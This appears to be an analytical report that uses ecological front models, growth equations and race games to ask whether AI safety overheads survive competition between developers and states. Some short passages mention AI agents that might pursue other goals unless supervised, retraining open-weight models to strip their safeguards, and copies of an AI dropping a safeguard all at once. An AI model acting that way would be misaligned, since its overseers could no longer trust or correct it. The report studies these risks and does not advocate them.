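If the stronger type holds half the patches, the weaker one must colonise more than twice as fast to survive. A weaker type that colonises 5% faster survives only if disturbances are so frequent that the stronger type holds less than 5% of the patches. So a small speed advantage can sustain a weaker competitor while a frontier is open, but almost never afterwards.

A slow competitor can lose its opportunity if the habitable zone moves. *Spreading dynamics for diffusive competition systems in shifting environments* (Giletti and Guo, 2026) models two species in a changing climate. Conditions become lethal behind a line that advances at a constant speed, while the land ahead is habitable and empty. One species is stronger but slower, as in Girardin and Lam's theorem.

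With the speeds from the earlier example, both species die out if the line advances at 2.1 or more. If it advances between 2.0 and 2.1, only the weak, fast species survives. If the line moves at 1.9, the strong species could outrun it alone, but the fast species is already in its way and slows it to 1.80. The lethal conditions then catch up with the strong species, though a few individuals may persist right at the line. Below 1.80, both survive and the strong species replaces the weak one as before.

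For some other parameters, there is a range of line speeds at which a large population of the strong species would survive but a small one would not. Giletti and Guo proved that the outcome can then depend on the starting populations and on how each species responds to the changing climate.

The closest equivalent for AI developers may be obsolescence. A slower developer with a more reliable product can win customers back from a faster rival only if the market still exists when it arrives. If each generation of models makes the previous one nearly worthless, the slower developer may never catch up, even though customers would choose its product if both were on sale together.

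### Which safety measures help in a contest

Because a slower competitor can lose everything or eventually win everything, depending on its strength in direct contest, it matters which safety measures also add strength. No one has measured a or b for AI developers, states or anything else that might have a safety overhead, so the rest of this section is informed guesswork.

Security is the clearest candidate. Protecting an AI model's weights from theft takes staff time and slows research, but it also makes it harder for a rival to copy the model or sabotage the computers that run it. In the model of advancing fronts, this reduces what the rival can gain from land that the careful party holds. Backups and independent checks on major decisions can also help an outpost survive an attack.

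Better control over one's own AI systems might add the most strength. A state or company that can trust its AI agents can give them more important work during a conflict. A rival that skipped this research would have to supervise its agents closely or risk them pursuing other goals. But this is an advantage only if the rival's systems are unreliable. If control turns out to be easy, both sides have it and the extra research used resources for no benefit.

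Testing before release can also help. More testing might have prevented the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. But a long delay that finds no faults only slows the developer down.

Other measures probably weaken a competitor in a contest. Rules against deceiving opponents or using certain weapons limit its options when the two sides meet. Protecting vulnerable humans ties up resources and gives an enemy something to threaten. Such rules might still attract allies, who have reason to prefer a partner that keeps its word, but the two-species model leaves out alliances.

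A modest advantage in holding back rivals may be enough to offset a small safety overhead. Suppose two types use the same resources, and safety measures lower one type's growth rate by 5% of its maximum. If those measures also let each of its members hold back the rival about 5.3% more than each of the rival's own members does, a small group of rivals can't grow in the safer type's territory. This protects the safer type against gradual infiltration, but it may still lose ground at a boundary with a rival that is already large.

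## Selection between fast and slow types within one expanding population

A careful population can lose its safeguards without meeting a rival. If a few members drop a costly safeguard and reach empty ground first, their descendants may settle most of what lies beyond. Buhler expected most selection for expansionist values to happen this way. Within eight generations, the same process changed how far laboratory beetles travelled. But where small groups can't survive alone, selection at the frontier can favour members who stay close to home, and can even stop the expansion.

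### Spatial sorting

Suppose toads are spreading across a continent and some travel further each year than others. After a year, the toads at the edge are mostly fast ones. They breed with whichever toads are nearby, so fast toads mate with each other, and their young inherit the traits that make them fast. The young start from the edge, and the process repeats. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Unlike ordinary natural selection, it works even if fast toads have no more young than slow ones. At many fronts they do have more, because food is plentiful at the edge and competitors are few, and this strengthens the effect.

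Cane toads are the best-known case. Their front advanced 10 to 15 kilometres a year after people introduced them to north-eastern Australia in the 1930s, and more recently it has advanced 50 to 60. *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on invasion fronts, links a fourfold increase in speed to adaptations such as longer limbs and greater endurance. Under the formula for a pulled front, that increase requires growth rate times dispersal rate to rise sixteenfold, which the toads could achieve by travelling four times as far in the same time.

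Some of the acceleration might have come from terrain that was easier to cross. Most field studies can't rule this out, because they measure the advance of the whole population or traits that plausibly affect movement. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* provides more direct evidence that the toads' own dispersal rates rose during the invasion.

Types that spread faster are often weaker in other ways. *Evolution at the Edge of Expanding Populations* (Déforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues, 2019) notes that the long-legged toads leading the invasion have lower birth rates, and that the pines invading South African shrubland have lighter seeds, which travel further but produce weaker seedlings. A safeguard that slowed a population's expansion could be lost in the same way that the toads lost some of their fertility.

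### Beetles with and without sorting

The toad invasion can't be repeated without sorting, but *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) reports an experiment that compared flour beetle expansions with and without it. The beetles lived in rows of flour-filled boxes joined by small holes. In some rows, they bred wherever they ended up. In others, the researchers shuffled the beetles between boxes every generation while keeping the number in each box the same, so good travellers couldn't accumulate at the edge.

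Over eight generations, the unshuffled populations spread 6% faster on average than the shuffled ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 11.6%. The researchers then raised descendants from each group under the same conditions. At low density, beetles from the edge dispersed 92% more than beetles from the core of the same populations and 35% more than shuffled beetles, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. The edge beetles' growth rate was 9.9% lower than the shuffled beetles'. From these measurements, the pulled-front formula predicts at most a 13% gain in speed. The real gain was probably smaller because the differences took time to develop and beetles behind the edge also contributed to the spread.

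The changes in dispersal probably didn't require new mutations. The original stock already contained good and bad travellers, and the expansion separated them. For a careful population, the initial mix of members therefore matters a lot. If some are already willing to skip a safeguard, selection can start with the first generation.

*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) reports a similar experiment with a different beetle. After ten generations, sorted populations had spread 8.9% further than shuffled ones. The variance in speed between populations was 41 times as large, and the two slowest populations were sorted ones. Sorting therefore raises the average speed but doesn't guarantee that any particular population gets faster.

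### How much growth a faster type can give up

Déforet and colleagues worked out when a type that moves faster but grows more slowly will take over the edge. They studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that swarms across soft gel. Mutants called hyperswarmers repeatedly appear when colonies evolve on gel. A change to a single gene gives these mutants several flagella, the whip-like tails that bacteria swim with. Hyperswarmers disperse about twice as fast as the original strain and grow about 10% more slowly.

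The theory uses two Fisher-KPP equations for types that share the same resources. Let r1 and D1 be the growth and dispersal rates of the established type, and r2 and D2 those of the mutant. The established type's front moves at v1 = 2√(r1D1). To keep up with it, a mutant with dispersal rate D2 needs a growth rate of v1²/(4D2). Any growth above that increases its share of the edge, at a rate of

r2 − v1²/(4D2) = (v2² − v1²)/(4D2)

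where v2 is the speed of the mutant's front when it spreads alone. The mutant takes over if this is positive, which means that v2 must exceed v1. How densely either type can fill settled ground makes no difference.

The rule also gives the largest share of its growth rate that a faster disperser can lose before it loses its advantage, which is 1 − D1/D2. A mutant that doubles its dispersal can lose up to half its growth rate. Hyperswarmers double their dispersal and lose only a tenth, so their front should be 34% faster. A mutant with 5% more dispersal can lose up to 4.8%.

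Experiments supported the rule. When the researchers started a colony with ten ordinary bacteria for every hyperswarmer, the hyperswarmers soon dominated the edge. Their frequency in the outermost millimetre rose at 0.39 per hour, in line with the formula. When the researchers put ordinary bacteria into a hyperswarmer colony, the hyperswarmers left them behind, even though the ordinary strain grows faster and wins in stirred liquid. The rule had exceptions in simulations with random births, deaths and movements, where a few slower mutants took over and a few faster ones failed.

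A mutant's location also matters. Déforet and colleagues implanted hyperswarmers at various distances behind the edge of an ordinary colony and found six hours later that distance mattered more than the number implanted. In their model, each extra 1.1 millimetres from the edge requires about 2.7 times as many hyperswarmers to gain the same share of it. Careless members deep inside settled territory are therefore much less of a threat to the frontier than a few already there.

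### How quickly safeguards disappear

The same formula shows how fast a population would lose a safeguard. The calculations here are this report's own. If careful and careless members disperse equally well and the safeguard slows growth by 5%, the careless members' advantage at the edge is 5% of their growth rate, as it would be in a well-mixed population. The next table shows how many times the careless type could double, with plentiful resources, before it made up half of the edge.

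| Careless members at the start | Doublings if the overhead is 5% | Doublings if the overhead is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a hundred | 130 | 660 |
| One in a million | 400 | 2,000 |
| One in a trillion | 800 | 4,000 |

An equal cut in dispersal gives the same figures, and cutting both growth and dispersal roughly halves them. Chance could also eliminate the careless type early if it started with only a few members.

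These figures apply to a stretch of the front where members mix freely. A careless type that took over one stretch of a wide front would still have to spread sideways into the rest, which takes much longer. A population whose members stay in separate territories can therefore keep its safeguards longer than one whose members mix.

Selection may first change a trait other than the one that carries the overhead. In *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues (2017) repeatedly took *Escherichia coli* from the edge of a spreading colony and used them to start the next one. On a rich diet, the bacteria spread almost 50% faster after five rounds, and they swam faster but grew more slowly. On a poor diet, they spread about three times as fast after ten rounds, and they grew faster but swam more slowly. Based on a model, the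 researchers suggested that the outcome depends on how much each trait can vary. By analogy, AI competition might remove the safeguards that are easiest to change before it removes those with the largest overhead.

### When selection favours the slow

Everything so far assumes that a lone migrant can multiply. In his 2015 model with an Allee effect, Korolev found that selection can instead favour members who disperse less. Suppose a mutant and the established type grow equally well and differ slightly in dispersal. For each unit of distance that the front travels, the mutant's share grows at a rate of

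(D2 − D1)/(6D1) × √(r/(2D1)) × (1 − 4c*/K)

As before, D2 is the mutant's dispersal rate, and c* is the density below which the population shrinks. When c* is less than a quarter of the full density K, the last bracket is positive and selection favors a mutant that disperses more. When c* is more than a quarter of K, the bracket is negative and selection favors a mutant that disperses less.

Fast dispersers lose because they spend more time ahead of the front, where density is too low for growth and many die. Their arrivals also raise the density at the outer edge, which helps everyone who comes later. Korolev compares this to a public good, with the slow dispersers as cheats because they benefit from the higher density while fewer of them die ahead of the front.

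He first simulated a contest between two types, one with half the dispersal rate of the other. The slower type declined when the threshold was 0.2 of full density and took over when it was 0.35. He then let dispersal evolve in simulations with random births and deaths, where one birth in 10,000 raised or lowered the newborn's dispersal by 10%. With the threshold at 0.2, dispersal rose to the highest value allowed and the invasion accelerated. With the threshold at 0.35, dispersal fell towards zero and the invasion stopped. The decline continued because the advantage depends on relative dispersal, so once a slower type had taken over, an even slower mutant had the same kind of advantage.

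A mutant can also lose by changing its dispersal too much. When the threshold is 0.2, small increases in dispersal help, but according to the exact solution a mutant with more than 1.8 times the usual dispersal loses. An increase as large as the hyperswarmers' would therefore fail. When the threshold is 0.35, a mutant with less than about a quarter of the usual dispersal falls behind.

This result offers careful populations only limited reassurance, because it concerns overheads on movement. Korolev shows that the effects of dispersal and of a growth penalty that is the same at every density simply add together. By this report's calculation, with the threshold at 0.35, 5% lower dispersal gives an advantage equal to about 0.5% of the population's peak growth rate. A growth penalty of 5% of the peak rate is a disadvantage ten times as large, and even halving dispersal would not quite make up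 for it. So a high threshold could protect a rule that makes settlers wait before leaving, but would do little for a safeguard that uses a noticeable share of their resources.

There is also evidence that an Allee effect doesn't always slow evolution down. Ochocki and Miller's beetles have trouble finding mates at low density, and small groups at the edge can die out, but the populations still evolved to spread faster.

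### When cooperators outrun defectors

Some safeguards burden their owner but also help its neighbours. For example, a settlement might share spare parts or warn others about a dangerous design. In biology, a defector takes such help without giving any. Defectors usually do better than cooperators in a dense, mixed population, but *The fate of cooperation during range expansions* (Korolev, 2013) showed that cooperators can escape them at a frontier.

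His model assumes that selection favours defectors at high density and cooperators at low density, as experiments with yeast have found under some conditions. On their own, cooperators spread into empty land at speed vc, and defectors invade land full of cooperators at speed vi. If vi is higher, the defectors always keep up. If vc is higher, the two types may still travel together, or the front may split, with cooperators settling new land and defectors following more slowly.

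For a simplified case in which defectors can't survive below a certain density, Korolev found an exact condition. The front splits if that density, as a share of full density, exceeds

(1 − √(1 − vi²/vc²))/2

If defectors invade at half the cooperators' speed, cooperators outrun them as long as defectors need at least 7% of full density to survive. If defectors invade at 90% of the cooperators' speed, the minimum needed rises to 28%. In one simulation where the two types separated, cooperators advanced at 0.69 and defectors at 0.44, so only cooperators occupied the outermost 36% of the range. When selection began to favour defectors at a lower density, both types advanced together at 0.66, which is 50% faster than defectors could spread through land full of cooperators.

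In the smooth equations, a tiny number of defectors eventually reaches the edge and multiplies, even if the cooperators began well ahead. In a population of whole individuals, a large enough gap between them and the edge keeps the defectors out for good. Random fluctuations can also create such a gap if vc exceeds vi, but this took about 10,000 generations in one simulation with 100 individuals at each site.

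Most safety overheads probably don't meet the model's conditions. Sharing spare parts might meet them, if a sparse group of sharers survives where a sparse group of hoarders would fail. A rule that protects wildlife or distant strangers burdens the settlements that follow it without helping their neighbors, so it gives careful members no such advantage at the edge.

Even after a split, mutation can produce new defectors among the cooperators, which limits the cooperators' lead. Korolev estimates that, when mutations are rare, the length of the region with only cooperators is inversely proportional to the square root of the mutation rate. Reducing the mutation rate by a factor of one hundred would therefore make the region ten times as long.

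### Chance and crowding

Each new stretch of a thin front descends from a few founders. If one of them carries a harmful mutation, chance alone may spread it to the whole population of that stretch. This is gene surfing, which Hallatschek's model of an advancing edge also produced. Harmful mutations can accumulate this way, and biologists call the resulting damage expansion load.

Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020), in *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, watched mutations build up in ten lines of *E. coli* with an unusually high mutation rate. The lines expanded across fresh plates for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations, and gained an average of 3.1 mutations a day. By the end, all ten produced smaller colonies than at the start. Most of the decline came between days 12 and 21; before that, helpful mutations seem to have offset harmful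 ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, strains that copied their DNA more accurately tended to improve as they expanded.

Surfing may also explain why flour beetle populations at the edge grew more slowly. If fast dispersal had reduced the beetles' fertility, the populations with the fastest dispersers should have grown the slowest. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found almost no correlation between dispersal and growth, and they consider it plausible that harmful genes had accumulated.

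Chance could help a careful population by carrying forward safeguards that slow its expansion. In the long run, chance seems more likely to hurt the population, because random damage breaks a complicated safeguard far more often than it creates one. A settlement could therefore lose its safeguards at a thin frontier even if they didn't slow its expansion at all.

But crowding can slow the loss of traits that reduce growth. Yeast cells at the edge of a colony push one another along, so a slow-growing cell can advance with its neighbours. *Collective motion conceals fitness differences in crowded cellular populations* tracked slow-growing mutants at the edges of yeast colonies and found that they left more descendants than models without pushing predict. Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2018), in *Physical interactions reduce the power of natural selection in growing yeast colonies*, also found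 that these forces helped slower strains survive longer. They used strains whose doubling times respond differently to temperature, so they could adjust the difference in growth rate.

Something like physical pushing could occur among settlers or companies if careful and careless members shared transport or supplies and had to advance together. The careless ones would then gain less from growing faster. This would only delay the outcome, unless the group also stopped its faster members from leaving.

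### Populations that copy themselves exactly

Unlike bacteria and beetles, AI systems could check their offspring against a master copy, which might remove much of the variation that selection at the frontier depends on. No experiment in this literature tests that idea, so the rest of this section is informed speculation.

Accidental copying errors would be easy to prevent. A computer can calculate a short code, or checksum, from the original design and reject any copy whose code differs. With a 256-bit checksum, about one random error in 10^77 would go unnoticed. By comparison, the bacteria that Bosshard and colleagues studied gained a mutation about every fourteen generations. These checks would nearly eliminate new surfing defects and expansion load in the design. Errors in building the hardware could still accumulate if each settlement made its machines with its predecessor's tools.

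Exact copying doesn't remove differences that already exist. If 1% of the founding systems lack a safeguard that slows growth by 5%, they will make up 1.4% of the edge after ten doublings and about a quarter after a hundred, even with no copying errors. A careful population therefore has to start with uniform safeguards as well as copy them accurately.

Systems that learn also change after they are copied, so two identical systems may behave differently after years in different places. If they pass on what they have learned, their descendants inherit the difference. Making every new system from the original design would prevent this, but it would lose useful discoveries along with harmful ones.

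Deliberate changes are probably a greater danger than accidents, because an engineer can remove ten safeguards in an afternoon without waiting for the kind of chance mutation that turns a bacterium into a hyperswarmer. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open AI model can already retrain it to remove its safeguards. The risk grows with the number of independent decision-makers. If each of a million settlements has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dropping a safeguard, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

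Identical AI systems might not count as independent decision-makers, since copies in the same situation would tend to make the same choice. A population of them could then go a very long time without a defection, but it could also lose a safeguard everywhere at once. If the original has a flaw that appears only in conditions its designers never tested, every copy that meets those conditions will show it.

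## Races without a frontier: market share, computing power and economic growth

Competition between AI developers mostly has no front, so the geometry that can protect a slower colony on open ground doesn't protect a slower company. The damage from a safety overhead depends on whether competitors grow faster or slower, in percentage terms, as they get bigger. Suppose two competitors start out equal, one has a 5% overhead on its growth, and together they grow from humanity's present power use to the full output of the Sun. The one with the overhead ends up with 18% of the total if growth is exponential, 47% if returns diminish strongly, and about a trillionth if returns increase strongly. AI developers also copy each other, which has so far kept many trailing developers within months of the leaders.

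The worked examples in this section are this report's calculations, apart from results that a named source reports.

### What would count as territory

AI development has rough equivalents for each part of a model of fronts, but none fits well.

| In a model of fronts | Closest equivalent for an AI developer | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty territory | Customers and tasks that no AI serves yet | A developer can reach all of them at once |
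| Growth | Revenue reinvested in chips, staff and research | Investors can supply money long before there is revenue |
| Dispersal | Entering a new country or industry | Companies choose where to go, and software is cheap to move |
| Occupied ground | Existing customers, chips and know-how | Customers switch or use several suppliers, chips become obsolete, and rivals copy know-how |

Chips are the closest thing to territory in AI competition, because two companies can't use the same processing time on the same chip. But a company doesn't need to own one chip to buy the next. It also has to keep replacing its chips, so it would lose its position if it stopped buying, even if no rival took any chips from it.

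Market share can also move much faster than any front. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At those rates, the ratio between their revenues changes about threefold every year. Cutting Anthropic's exponential growth rate by 5% would leave it growing 8.9-fold a year, a tiny change compared with the gap between the two companies. An overhead of a few percent clearly isn't the main reason one is currently growing faster than the other, though the companies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are harmless to its growth.

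### Three growth laws

Without geography, a simple equation describes how a competitor grows:

dx/dt = a·x^p

Here x is the competitor's size, which could be its revenue, its computing power or the output of a whole economy. The number a is its efficiency, and p sets how growth changes with size. Chemists use this equation for molecules that copy themselves. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, applied it to money and gave the solution for a competitor that starts at size x0:

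x(t) = [x0^(1−p) + (1−p)at]^(1/(1−p))

When p is below 1, percentage growth slows as a competitor gets bigger, so differences in starting size gradually stop mattering. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) shows that shares settle in proportion to a^(1/(1−p)). If p is one half and a safety overhead lowers a by 5%, the careful competitor settles permanently at 0.95², or about 90%, of its rival's size.

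Small competitors are also hard to eliminate under this law. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) considers two types in a reactor that keeps their total constant, with one type at a very small share, δ. The rare type grows in proportion to δ^p, but the outflow removes it only in proportion to δ. If p is one half and δ is one millionth, δ^p is one thousandth, so growth far outweighs losses and the rare type recovers. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) adds that a type with diminishing returns can drive out one that grows exponentially, while the reverse is impossible in principle. A careful developer might be in a similar position if its first few customers were easy to win and very loyal.

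When p equals 1, growth is exponential, and the ratio between two competitors changes by the same factor over equal periods of time, as it does in a stirred yeast culture.

When p is above 1, bigger competitors grow faster in percentage terms. The equation then gives an infinite size after a finite time, 1/((p−1)·a·x0^(p−1)), so in reality something has to stop the growth first. Until then, the competitor with the larger value of a·x0^(p−1) keeps growing relative to its rival, with no upper limit in the equation. A head start can therefore make up for a safety overhead. If p is 2 and the overhead lowers a competitor's a by 5%, it needs to start more than 5.3% larger than its rival to end up with almost all of the combined total. If p is 1.1, it needs to start more than 67% larger.

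Nobody knows the right value of p for AI developers. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite the economist Brian Arthur's view that resource-based firms have diminishing returns and knowledge-based firms have increasing returns. An AI developer needs chips and electricity as well as ideas, so it is both kinds of firm, and p may well change as either resources or ideas become scarce.

### From today's power use to the Sun's

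Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 19 trillion times as much, or roughly 44 doublings.

Suppose growth is exponential and a safety overhead removes a fraction τ of one side's growth rate. The earlier example of a 1% difference in growth rates follows a general rule: after n doublings by the faster side, the slower side's relative size has changed by a factor of

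2^(−τn)

For a 1% overhead and 44 doublings, this is 0.74, so a careful side that started level would finish with 42% of the total. For a 5% overhead, it is 0.22, and the careful side would finish with 18%. The next table applies the general equation to the same amount of growth.

| Value of p | Careful side's final share, 1% overhead | Careful side's final share, 5% overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
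| 0.5 | 49.5% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 38% |
| 1 (exponential) | 42% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2 | Six trillionths | One trillionth |

The size of the overhead matters less than p. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 roughly doubles the share that a careful side with a 5% overhead keeps, and raising p to 1.1 reduces that share to almost nothing. At p = 2, the careful side grows only twentyfold while its rival grows by a factor of trillions.

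These results hold for any doubling time, but they assume that the overhead stays constant, that neither side takes anything from the other, and that there is no copying. The last assumption is clearly false for AI.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson examines increasing returns for whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. He illustrates the argument using the growth equation with p = 2, so whichever country starts largest eventually produces almost everything.

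If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows like one big economy, and a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

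No country can make everything it needs, most obviously semiconductors. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He still thinks a country might do it, because an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover, and separating gradually would be less painful.

Davidson finds copying a much more serious objection. Followers can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States, so American AI systems would probably direct workers in German factories, for example. The robots built there would be in Germany, and so would the robots that those robots built. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

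If 51 of 100 equal parties band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might refuse to band together in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could overcome that fear. That seems right for a single country but less certain for an alliance.

A small safety overhead hardly affects Davidson's argument. At p = 2, a careful bloc with a 5% overhead needs 51.3% of combined output, instead of 50%, to come out ahead. With 60% it keeps the lead despite the overhead, and with 45% it would lose even if it dropped every safeguard. The overhead matters most when the blocs are almost exactly tied, because then even a 1% overhead decides the result.

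A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the world within nine months. Davidson first expected capital to double about once a year after human-level AI, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible once AI had rapidly improved its own software.

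### Earth first, then the Sun

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that is ahead on Earth could use its lead to claim resources in space. Davidson thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent even if each country claimed resources only in proportion to its output. Without such claims, a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would catch up.

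One proposal in space governance describes successive contests for the Earth, the Sun's energy and the galaxy. It treats the contest for the Sun as a race to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The early collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors, so the swarm grows slowly at first and then very fast. After four years, the leader's first collectors have multiplied about eightyfold. If the leader began with $500 million of equipment, a rival that started four years later would need $40 billion to match it.

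On these numbers, delay looks much worse than a growth overhead. Eightyfold growth is 6.3 doublings, so after four years a competitor that started on time with a 5% overhead would be 20% smaller than the leader, while one that waited four years to start would be one-eightieth of the leader's size.

Critics of the proposal doubt that a one-year delay would ever happen, because if it were decisive, everyone with the technology would start at once. Machines that could copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, so the contest might be over before anyone built much in orbit. Another critic disputed that a country could build the first part of a swarm secretly, since getting there from today's technology would take a programme larger than Apollo. These objections about timing and secrecy depend on rivals watching closely and having the means to respond, though they seem strong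 to methodical planners.

### Races with a single prize

In other models, AI development is a race to a finish line. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity is a number e between 0, where teams don't care who succeeds, and 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

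Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than a rival's victory. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is above 1. At that point no team gains by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

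Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If μ is 2 and two teams have maximum enmity, both choose full safety when they know nothing about capabilities. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each team knows its own capability and to 42% if each knows both. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where its rivals are.

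In the model, a small overhead also rarely decides a race when capabilities vary widely. If one of two teams takes extra precautions that lower its score by 5% of the range of capabilities, it still wins 45% of the time.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, take a different approach, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p_r. (In this model s is a speed, not a safety level.) When the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, everyone is better off if all developers are safe, provided that p_r is above 1 − 1/s. But safe development spreads only if p_r is above

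1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from how developers divide the prize when they meet. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Its total across the two cases is three times as large, before allowing for its speed and the risk of disaster.

Between the two limits, developers choose unsafe methods even though all of them would prefer a safe race. This happens when the risk is between 33% and 78% if unsafe developers are 50% faster, and between 5% and 68% if they are only 5% faster. So shrinking the safety overhead doesn't solve the problem in a short race, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

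Long races are different because developers earn most of their money along the way. With a 60% risk, unsafe developers dominated Han and colleagues' short races, but safe developers and those that copied their opponent's last move dominated the long ones. Developers can also share these profits. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), they divide the market in proportion to their speed, so a developer that is 5% faster than its only rival gets 51.2% of it. A developer with a 5% overhead could therefore lose about one percentage point of the market or lose everything, depending mainly on whether AI has a finishing line.

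Whether a remedy helps also depends on the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe development reduces such development where the race is harmful, but blocks useful innovation where the risk is low.

Real people may pay less attention to risk than these formulas suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was their response to an opponent's last choice, mentioned earlier, but the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests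 had failed.

### How far behind the followers are

If small disadvantages compounded without limit among AI developers, those behind should fall steadily further back. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually trail the best closed models, so they provide a rough test of this.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from an index designed for comparisons over time.

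| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag here grows between a developer's releases and shrinks with each new one, rather than widening steadily, so a single date can be misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 and was 93 days behind by 3 December, but 29 of those days had passed since its release.

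Other measures give similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The newsletter Interconnects, however, describes "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

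The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score with private models well before they release anything. Greater caution isn't why open developers trail, so their lag doesn't measure the size of a safety overhead, though it does show that a developer can stay behind for years without disappearing.

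### How copying limits the loss

Copying can turn slower growth into a fixed delay. Suppose a leader's capability grows at rate g and a careful follower has an overhead τ on that rate. Let G be the logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The overhead widens this gap at rate τg, while copying closes it at a rate σG, because there is more to copy when the gap is large:

dG/dt = τg − σG

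The gap stops growing when G = τg/σ. The leader takes τ/σ to cover a gap of that size, so the follower stays that much time behind. If copying alone would halve a gap in one year, σ is 0.69 per year, and a follower with a 5% overhead settles 26 days behind. If halving takes ten years, the follower settles about nine months behind. Faster progress doesn't lengthen the delay unless it also makes copying harder.

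There is good evidence that ideas spread, though nobody has measured σ. Davidson says DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques. He also thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer. Companies can also train on the answers of a rival's model or steal the rival's files.

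Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously. The company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to internal evidence about its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Leaks could become rarer if AI systems do nearly all of a company's research, because fewer people will know its secrets. A company with better AI may also be better at keeping hackers out. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that in the near future China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

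Copying spreads methods but not chips, power stations or customers. A careful developer could stay 26 days behind in technique while its share of the world's computing power kept falling. Copying also hurts a careful leader, because rivals benefit from its discoveries without doing the work.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps build better AI is the clearest reason to think p could rise above 1. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

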